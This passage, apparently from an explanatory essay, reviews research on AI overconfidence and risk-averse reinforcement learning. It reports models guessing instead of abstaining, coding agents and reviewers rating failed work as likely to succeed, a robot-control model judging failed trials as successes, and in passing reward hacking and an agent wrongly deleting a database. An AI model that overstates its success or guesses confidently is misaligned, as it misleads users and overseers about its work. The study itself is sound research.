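Not every penalty for misplaced confidence has this property. Statisticians often score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which also encourages honest probabilities. But if that score replaced the squared error here, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose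 whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

### Does the calibration reward work?

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained some models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They trained other models on mathematics problems, then tested every model on kinds of questions it had not trained on.

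To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so an average of zero means perfect calibration.

| Training | Accuracy, training task | Calibration gap, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
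| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

On the training tasks, the calibration reward greatly reduced the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and it barely lowered accuracy. On other tasks the gap roughly halved, but it was still 21 points, which is far too wide for anyone who needs to know whether "90% sure" means 90% or 70%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

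The results for the right-or-wrong reward only partly support the usual claim that such training damages calibration. On HotpotQA the calibration gap narrowed from 53 points to 37, but only because the answers got better. The trained model was still wrong 37% of the time, so a 37-point gap means it behaved as if it were 100% sure of everything, and its confidence was no better than a coin toss at picking out the correct answers. On other tasks, where accuracy hardly improved, the gap widened by 6 points. Before reward training, the model was already badly overconfident, so the training made an existing problem somewhat worse on unfamiliar questions. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, which used the probabilities inside the network, because Damani and colleagues asked their model to write its confidence as a number. Pretraining gives a model little reason to do that well.

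Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced the HotpotQA gap only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the calibration reward had a gap of 9 points even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A separate network trained to judge the answers did nearly as well, with gaps of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on other tasks, but it requires running two large models instead of one. In mathematics the separate network was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, giving a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the calibration reward. Damani and colleagues matched that 78% by first showing their model 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other tasks then fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

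### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so it covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which it produced a wrong answer instead of holding back. The lowest rates belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% and its cheaper sibling GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

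The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model with this rate that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and holds back, or is only partly right, on the remaining 164. Other companies use "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model.

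The ranking of models on the same test also depends on whether wrong answers are penalized. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the page. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. That is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly, an even higher rate than Astra's. Carbon's figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, which gives it a higher net score than Fable 5.1, 54, despite fewer correct answers.

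Models can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose a little. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but this is not strictly comparable with the 51% because the company has since removed the easiest questions from the test. The company's main ranking now gives models credit for not guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the overall score and a low guessing rate for 5%.

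### Agents that predict their own success

Language models increasingly work as agents that edit files and run commands, so a false belief can lead to a bad action as well as a bad answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. For each task, another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Partway through, it saw the work so far. At the end, it saw the finished code change and could explore the files but not run the tests.

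| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Predicted three-quarters of the way through | Predicted from the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, and for Claude it ended below the actual success rate. But it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. A reviewer that saw the finished code was confident again. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing neat code, but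 the solution failed.

After being told to look for bugs, the reviewer gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance. GPT's estimates fell equally on both, so they became no better at separating successes from failures. A simple statistical correction of GPT's original estimates reduced its calibration gap to 1 point, compared with 30 points after the bug hunt. But the original estimates ranked a success above a failure only 58% of the time, so correcting them mostly amounts to giving every task about a 35% chance of success, which hardly helps anyone decide which code to check.

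Other studies found the same tendency on different tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, and newer Claude models seemed less overconfident than older ones. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot and then judged whether they had completed the task. DeepSeek V3.1 judged every trial a success, including those it failed. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed a trial, so the results don't show how it would have judged a failure.

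An agent's stated confidence can also look more informative than it is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a squared-error reward like Damani and colleagues' to agents doing household tasks in a text game. Before this training, a small model that succeeded on about 20% of tasks stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the start of all 64 test tasks. Over whole episodes, its confidence seemed to predict the outcome fairly well, but a rule that simply lowers confidence with every step can do as well or better, because long attempts tend to fail. A fair test of whether an agent can foresee failure therefore uses its confidence at the start, before the length of the attempt provides any evidence about the outcome.

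Overconfidence matters more when no one can undo the mistake. Bad code usually wastes some of a reviewer's time, but an agent that deletes a live database may destroy the only copy. Suppose a wrong deletion does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, the agent should delete only if it is more than 99% sure. That rule is safe only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, when Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, the code worked only about a fifth of the time.

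### Frequent mistakes and rare ones

Like the turkey, these agents are most confident when they should be worried, but their problem is different. The turkey's record contained no bad days, so no method of scoring its forecasts could have taught it to expect one. A language model gives many wrong answers during training, and developers can identify them by checking its work, so the reward could have penalized them from the start. Changing the reward can therefore fix much of this overconfidence without any new kind of experience.

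The same change does very little to reduce overconfidence about rare disasters. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a model that claims certainty when its true chance of being right is $p$ loses only $(1-p)^2$ on average compared with stating $p$. If it is wrong half the time, the loss is 0.25, which is a strong incentive to state less confidence. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, the loss is one millionth. Training would hardly distinguish an agent that reports 99.9% confidence from one that reports 100%, even if the thousandth case is the deleted database. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty without limit, but only once the failure has appeared in training, and it can also reward a model for deliberately answering with nonsense.

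## Does it help to weigh bad outcomes more heavily?

Standard training maximizes the average return, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. Designers can replace the average with an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight. This can make an agent much more careful about dangers that appear in its training data, but it helps with other dangers only if someone has listed them as possible.

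### The average of the worst cases

The most common of these objectives is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in a chosen worst share of episodes. If $q_\beta$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes, the CVaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_\beta \, d\beta$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ this is the average of the worst 1%, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average.

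CVaR can change the hospital robot's behaviour if the risk is known. If one fast delivery in 5,000 ends in a fall that loses 2,000 points, the fast policy still averages 79.6 points, against 60 for the cautious one. But falls make up 2% of the fast policy's worst 1% of deliveries, which lowers their average from 80 points to 40, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at the 1% level would slow down. At the 5% level, the fast policy's average is 72, still above 60, and the agent would keep speeding.

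In the task with the 1-in-10,000 disaster, the risky action usually earns 1 but occasionally also costs 50,000. Disasters make up 1% of its worst 1% of episodes, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.01} = 0.01 \times (-49{,}999) + 0.99 \times 1 = -499$$

The true average is −4, so both objectives favour the safe action, which earns 0. But after 1,000 risky episodes an agent has usually seen no disaster. Its ten worst episodes then all earned 1, so it estimates both the CVaR and the average as +1, and both objectives favour the risky action. Similarly, the farmer fed the turkey on all ten of its worst days out of 1,000.

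Maximizing CVaR is equivalent to maximizing the average under a worst-case change in the probabilities, as Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. At the 1% level, this change can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 100. Raising the disaster's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 gives an average of −499 again. But if the agent estimates that probability as zero, it remains zero when multiplied by 100, so CVaR still leaves the disaster out.

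### Training on the worst episodes

The standard way to train a policy on CVaR is to run a batch of $N$ episodes, find the return $\hat q$ that marks off the worst share $\alpha$, and discard everything above it. The gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, so each update makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely and ignores the actions of the best ones. At the 5% level the method throws away 95% of the data, so it needs 20 times as many episodes as ordinary training to learn from the same number.

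The discarded episodes may also contain the behaviour the agent should learn. Greenberg and colleagues show this in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, averaging 32. Over all trips through the zone, the average loss to the guard is 6.4 points, so the short route has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of those trips, the loss to the guard averages about 76 points, so the long route has the better CVaR.

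The standard method, trained on the worst 5% of episodes, never learned the long route. The agent took that route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the method never used them because none were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes and scored exactly −32 in each. Every $R_i$ then equalled $\hat q$, so the gradient was zero.

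Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success* and prove that a policy is unlikely to escape it by chance. If a quarter of the policy's episodes share the same lowest return and each batch contains 400 episodes, its chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in 10 million.

The disaster task has the same problem. If an agent chooses each action half the time and no disaster occurs, its worst 1% of episodes are all safe ones with a return of 0, so it learns nothing. Ordinary training would do worse, because it would push the agent towards the risky action.

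Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, changes training in two ways. Training starts with all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst share of them, so the agent learns from successes early on. A sampler also makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by posting the guard more often, and the algorithm gives those episodes less weight to compensate. In the maze, the agent learned the short route with gradual narrowing alone, and with the sampler alone it still failed to learn from its successes. It learned the long route when training combined the two.

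They also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver, who braked hard in about 4% of episodes. In the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's total penalty was 28% lower than that of the other methods, and it avoided the rare collisions of an agent trained on the average return. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even when judged by CVaR. But CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, and, as with Paul and colleagues' method for the simulated ant, someone must already know which conditions to vary.

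Later methods use the discarded episodes without controlling the environment. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but caps high returns, so a spectacular success counts no more than an adequate one. The paper proves that this produces the best policy by CVaR if the cap equals the cutoff for that policy's worst share of returns. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it during training.

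*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second training signal that is based on estimated quantiles of the return and uses every episode. In a similar maze, the standard method again failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping found the safe route in only some of ten training runs, while Luo and Delage's method found it reliably. However, every visit to this maze's dangerous square brought a random reward with a standard deviation of 30, so the agents had plenty of chances to learn about the danger.

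### Estimating losses beyond the record

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that can estimate losses larger than any yet observed. It relies on a theorem about the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess larger than $y$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

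The scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. In the limit as $\xi$ approaches 0, the probability of exceeding a given size falls exponentially with that size. Higher values of $\xi$ mean fatter tails.

The method fits this curve to moderately bad losses, which are fairly common, and extends it to the very bad ones. In 10,000 episodes, the worst 0.1% contains only ten losses, while the worst 5% contains 500. If those 500 losses all exceed 20 and the fitted curve has a scale of 5, the estimated average of the worst 0.1% is about 45 when $\xi$ is 0, 63 when it is 0.2 and 107 when it is 0.4. The agent no longer needs many extreme losses to make this estimate, but a modest error in the shape $\xi$ can change it greatly.

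*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits such a tail to the estimated returns of every action in every situation. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) fits it to the total cost of an episode, and this worked better than ordinary CVaR when extreme losses were scarce. But the algorithm had to test a small change to each policy parameter separately, so it was practical only for policies with few parameters.

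*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026) extended the method to neural networks. The agent sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The share starts at 100 and the fixed price is 140. If the share price rises far above 140, the agent has to cover the difference. It can protect itself by holding shares, and it adjusts its holding daily for 63 days. The simulated share price jumps about once every ten years on average, usually upwards and typically by about half.

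They trained two identical networks to reduce the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, one using the observed losses and the other using a fitted tail. They then tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, chosen because the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. Positive numbers in the table are losses.

| Loss | Ordinary paths: observed losses | Ordinary paths: fitted tail | Extreme paths: observed losses | Extreme paths: fitted tail |
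|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail reduced the average loss on extreme paths by 43% and made almost no difference on ordinary paths. It did better on extreme paths at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths, although neither policy improved steadily with more data.

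Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not mean an equal reduction in overall risk, since the extreme paths are only one in 1,000. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail made early training faster and steadier, but both methods ended with a similar average for the worst 0.1% of losses, the quantity they were meant to reduce. The fitted tail therefore helped most clearly with large price rises, rather than with the worst losses of every kind.

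The disasters in this study also appeared in the training data. About 2.5% of the simulated paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,000 such paths.

The algorithm fits the tail by assuming that losses above the threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution. It tests the fit at 20 thresholds and uses the observed losses instead if none is acceptable, but passing the test does not prove the assumption. It also keeps $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5, which excludes tails so fat that the variance is infinite.

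Above all, the method assumes that moderate losses help predict extreme ones, which isn't true in the disaster task. If the ordinary reward is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a tail fitted to disaster-free episodes would put the worst result in 10,000 at around −0.9. The disaster lowers the reward by 50,000 and has a separate cause that doesn't show up in the ordinary rewards.

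### The worst plausible world

Planning methods often treat estimated probabilities as exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, which are often poorly known. A robust Markov decision process replaces each estimate with a set of probabilities that the data do not rule out. The agent then looks for the policy with the best average return in the worst of these possible worlds:

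$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[G]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible worlds. This objective can account for how little data the agent has, unlike CVaR computed from a sample.

In the disaster task, suppose the designers know that a loss of 50,000 is possible but not how likely it is. After 1,000 trials without a disaster, the rule of three allows a probability of up to 0.3%. In the worst of these worlds, the risky action's average is

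$$1 - 0.003 \times 50{,}000 = -149$$

so the agent chooses the safe action, although its record contains nothing but gains. It would need 150,000 clean trials before the risky action's worst case reached zero. With a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a disaster would almost certainly happen before then.

The calculation works only because the designers included the loss of 50,000. If they had varied only the frequencies of outcomes already in the record, every possible world would have given the risky action a reward of 1. $\mathcal{P}$ can account for uncertainty about how often listed events happen, but not for events that nobody listed.

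Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, shows how to solve longer problems of this kind one step at a time. The value of a state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[r + V(s')\right]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible probabilities for the next state $s'$ after action $a$. Engineers can build these sets from past data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, for example, describes a region that contains the true values with a probability chosen in advance. The extra computation can be small, and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) reports practically none for its algorithm.

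The step-by-step solution assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case at each state and step can be chosen independently of the others. Suppose cleaners mop either corridor A or corridor B each night, but never both. A robot that plans with this assumption will prepare for both corridors on a route to be wet, and may take a long detour to avoid a situation that never occurs. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption is not always appropriate.

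### Training against an adversary

It is hard to write down a set of possible worlds for a complicated robot. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second agent, the adversary, looks for bad conditions during training. It disturbs the first agent, the protagonist, as the protagonist tries to do its task, for example by pushing on a simulated robot's feet. The adversary loses whatever reward the protagonist gains. The algorithm freezes one agent while it trains the other, then switches.

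*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why training against an adversary is unstable. The adversary keeps changing, often before the protagonist has learned to cope with the previous version. An adversary that is too strong can also prevent the protagonist from learning anything, so designers limit the force it may use.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train several value networks instead of one and average their estimates, which makes the updates less noisy. Early in training, they also add a bonus where the networks disagree so that the protagonist explores more, and they gradually reduce this bonus. After training, they froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, much as Tseng and colleagues did with Go programs. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

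| Simulated task | Original adversarial method | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 107 | 335 |
| Running on two legs | 258 | 342 |
| Hopping on one leg | 14 | 97 |
| Running like a cheetah | 268 | 313 |

The newer method did better in all four tasks, and also when Wu and colleagues changed properties such as mass and friction instead of using an adversary. But they did not test an agent trained without an adversary against new adversaries, so the table does not show how much adversarial training itself helped.

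An adversary can find combinations of pushes that no designer would think to test, but it can use only the disturbances its designers give it. If it can push the hospital robot but cannot change the floor, the robot will learn to keep its balance on dry floors. An adversary that could change the floor's grip might expose the danger of wet floors, but a designer would first have to think of letting it do so.

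### What caution costs

Caution can lose more than it saves, even when the danger is real. The hospital robot gives up 20 points on every delivery when it slows down, or 100,000 points for each fall it prevents. If a fall does only 2,000 points of harm, slowing down isn't worth it. If the hospital would still want the robot to slow down, then the 2,000-point penalty is too small to reflect how much the hospital cares about falls. Raising the penalty above 100,000 would make the cautious policy best under the ordinary average too.

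A badly trained risk-averse agent can be more cautious than the risk requires. In another of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, an agent rented servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surged. The standard CVaR method ran eight servers at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more during a surge, and it did better than the standard method on both CVaR and the average. An agent trained on the average normally ran only four and handled surges less well.

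Some methods apply CVaR at every step instead of to the whole episode, which makes it easier to optimize. Mead and colleagues note that the result is hard to interpret and can be too cautious or too optimistic. For example, an agent that focuses on the worst 1% of outcomes at each of ten independent steps gives weight to a run of bad luck with a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$.

Milder caution can improve ordinary performance. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) train on every episode but give the worse ones more influence. In their main setting, an episode at the 1st percentile counts about ten times as much as one at the 99th. They tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects among obstacles. In five of six tasks, the agents earned more total reward and had fewer or less serious accidents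 than agents trained with two standard algorithms. The sixth task needed a milder weighting.

Training took 13% longer on average. Markowitz and colleagues think the method helps because it keeps agents exploring and focuses learning on the situations they handle worst. Accidents were common in these tasks, so learning to avoid them also raised average performance. Avoiding a 1-in-10,000 disaster would barely change average performance unless the disaster were extremely severe.

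### Is the objective at fault, or the agent's knowledge?

An agent that maximizes the average outcome would choose the safe action in the disaster task if it knew every probability. Its mistake after 1,000 trials without a disaster therefore comes entirely from not knowing those probabilities.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, June 2026) shows that an agent can be cautious without any special objective. In its model, the agent's position is a number, such as an amount of money, and reaching zero is a permanent catastrophe. A safe action adds 1. A risky action has a 65% chance of adding 24 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent's reward is the change in its position, with a penalty of 100 for the catastrophe.

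The policy with the highest average return takes the safe action in the 30 positions nearest zero, even though the risky action earns more on average at each step. An agent far from zero can expect about 102 points of discounted future reward. Reaching zero incurs the penalty and forfeits that reward, so the agent first moves to a position where it can survive a loss.

An agent that learned by trial and error reproduced this behaviour, but it had experienced the catastrophe of reaching zero many times in training. Chen trained it for 500,000 episodes, started each at a random position and made about half of the agent's choices random. If it had never reached zero, it would not have learned to treat positions near zero differently.

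However, knowing about a catastrophe does not always make an agent cautious. In another version of the model, the safe action subtracts 16 points, while the risky one adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise subtracts 50. The risky action loses more on average (18 points), but the best policy takes it in the 16 positions nearest zero, because the safe action would lead straight to catastrophe there and a win would postpone it. Chen found such gambling in all 69 declining environments tested. The model has only one dimension and two actions, so it is uncertain how far this applies to more complicated tasks.

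A betting game used by Mead and colleagues isolates the effect of the objective. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. It can stake any share of its tokens, and a win pays the amount staked. To maximize its average result, it should stake everything every time, which leaves it with 1,024 tokens 26% of the time and nothing the other 74%, for an average of about 268. More data would not make this policy safer, because it already maximizes the average under the true odds. An agent that maximizes CVaR would hold some tokens back.

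## Can an agent doubt itself and act on the doubt?

An agent can estimate the limits of its own knowledge and behave differently beyond them, instead of weighing bad outcomes more heavily. It has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar and then respond sensibly, and either step can fail on its own. The hospital robot might detect a strange floor but drive on at full speed, or it might have a rule to stop on strange floors but fail to recognize a wet floor as strange. Plaut separates these two problems in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* and notes that researchers have studied detection widely in image classification but much less in agents that act.

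### Five networks and a shiny floor

A common detector is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, training pulls the networks towards the same answer. Where data are thin, their answers depend more on the starting weights, so they tend to disagree. The size of the disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. If $N$ networks estimate the return of an action as $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$, their mean and standard deviation are

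$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Q_i \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N (Q_i - \mu)^2}$$

An agent can then mark down actions on which the networks disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the mean by a number that grows with the disagreement. If the ensemble is the only source of doubt, the score is

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + k\sigma}$$

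where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the hospital robot has five networks, $k$ is 0.1, and the robot meets a floor that is shinier than any in its training.

| Floor and speed | Five estimates of the return | Mean | Standard deviation | Reduced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor, fast | 78, 78, 80, 82, 82 | 80 | 2 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary floor, slow | 58, 58, 60, 62, 62 | 60 | 2 | 50.0 |
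| Shiny floor, fast | 50, 50, 70, 90, 90 | 70 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Shiny floor, slow | 54, 54, 58, 62, 62 | 58 | 4 | 41.4 |

On the ordinary floor, the robot goes fast whether it uses the mean or the reduced score. On the shiny floor, the mean is still higher for going fast, but the reduced score is higher for going slowly, so a robot that uses the reduced score slows down even though it has never fallen.

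When the mean is negative, division raises an action's score as the networks disagree more. An action with a mean of −50 scores −50 if the networks agree and about −17 if their standard deviation is 20. Singha's proof that doubt always lowers the score assumes a positive mean. Subtracting a multiple of $\sigma$ avoids the problem, but Singha prefers division because it penalizes uncertain actions less abruptly.

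A more serious problem is that all the networks can agree and be wrong. If the water on the floor doesn't show in the camera image, the five networks receive the same input as on a dry floor and give the same estimates, between 78 and 82. In the task with the 1-in-10,000 disaster, five networks that learn from the same 1,000 disaster-free episodes agree that the risky action is worth about 1. Even if each network had its own 1,000 risky episodes, there is a 61% chance that the combined data would include no disasters. The networks differ in how they extend the data to new inputs, so their disagreement gives no warning of a danger that is missing from both the data and the inputs.

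### Asking for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested methods for detecting when an agent should ask for help. They used the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin when the coin has been moved, and trained a helper on levels with the coin in random places. The agent then played 1,000 such levels, and whenever it asked for help, the helper chose its next action. Asking carried no penalty, so they compared methods that asked equally often.

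Some methods had the agent ask for help based on its own action probabilities, for example when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. All of these methods did better than no help, but the timing was poor. The agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Trinh and colleagues also tried a separate anomaly detector on either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, especially with the internal representation.

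However, none of these methods beat asking for help at random, which clearly outperformed the methods that used action probabilities and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they spread the help over the whole level, so the helper could often steer the agent before it passed the coin.

To find out why detection failed, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to call the helper, using the test levels themselves, which a designer could not normally do. The program given the screen image called the helper in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation called it in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without. It had learned to call the helper near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's network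 does not represent the coin, because in training it could earn every reward without doing so. A detector that relies on that network therefore can't detect that the coin has moved.

Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up experiment, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the helper took over for the rest of the level. Ensembles and anomaly detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to hand over. Two simple rules did better. One was to ask for help when the most likely action had a low probability, and the other to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed probability works because levels that go badly last longer, which gives the agent more chances to ask. But Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the far wall killed the agent, a long delay would no longer be a useful warning.

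Language models may provide a better signal for a detector. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models' answer probabilities were badly calibrated but still helped to predict which answers were correct, especially in more capable models. That can be enough to decide when to ask. If a model gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8, those probabilities could be far from its accuracy, but a rule to ask below 0.85 would catch every mistake.

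Even perfect detection of unfamiliar situations isn't enough for an agent to decide what to do in them. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training establishes whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The robot needs either more information or a rule for acting without it.

### Planning for the worst credible world

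One such rule is to assume the worst among the possibilities the agent takes seriously. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that does this. It has a large collection of world models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. It gives every model a probability and revises these by Bayes' rule. To choose a policy, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then solves

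$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is the set of models it has taken and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robust Markov decision process has the same form, but there the designers choose the set of possible worlds. Here the set depends on the agent's own beliefs and changes as it learns.

Suppose the hospital robot has two models of shiny floors. It assigns 92% probability to the model in which they grip like any other floor and 8% to the one in which they are slippery. Going fast is worth 0.8 if the floor grips and 0.1 if it is slippery, while going slowly is worth 0.6 either way. The average for going fast is about 0.74, so an agent that maximizes the average goes fast. With $\beta = 0.9$, the pessimistic agent also goes fast, because the first model's probability alone exceeds the threshold.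 With $\beta = 0.95$, it has to include the second model too. The worst case is then 0.1 for going fast and 0.6 for going slowly, so it slows down. More deliveries on ordinary floors would not change this, because both models predict them equally well.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try new things, so it may never find out that shiny floors are safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, which could be a person or an existing safe program. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the sampled mentor would take a dry detour worth 0.7, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent's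 own worst case is 0.6, it defers with 5% probability. If going slowly were impossible, its worst case would be 0.1 and the probability would rise to 30%. The agent always defers when its worst case is zero whatever it does.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

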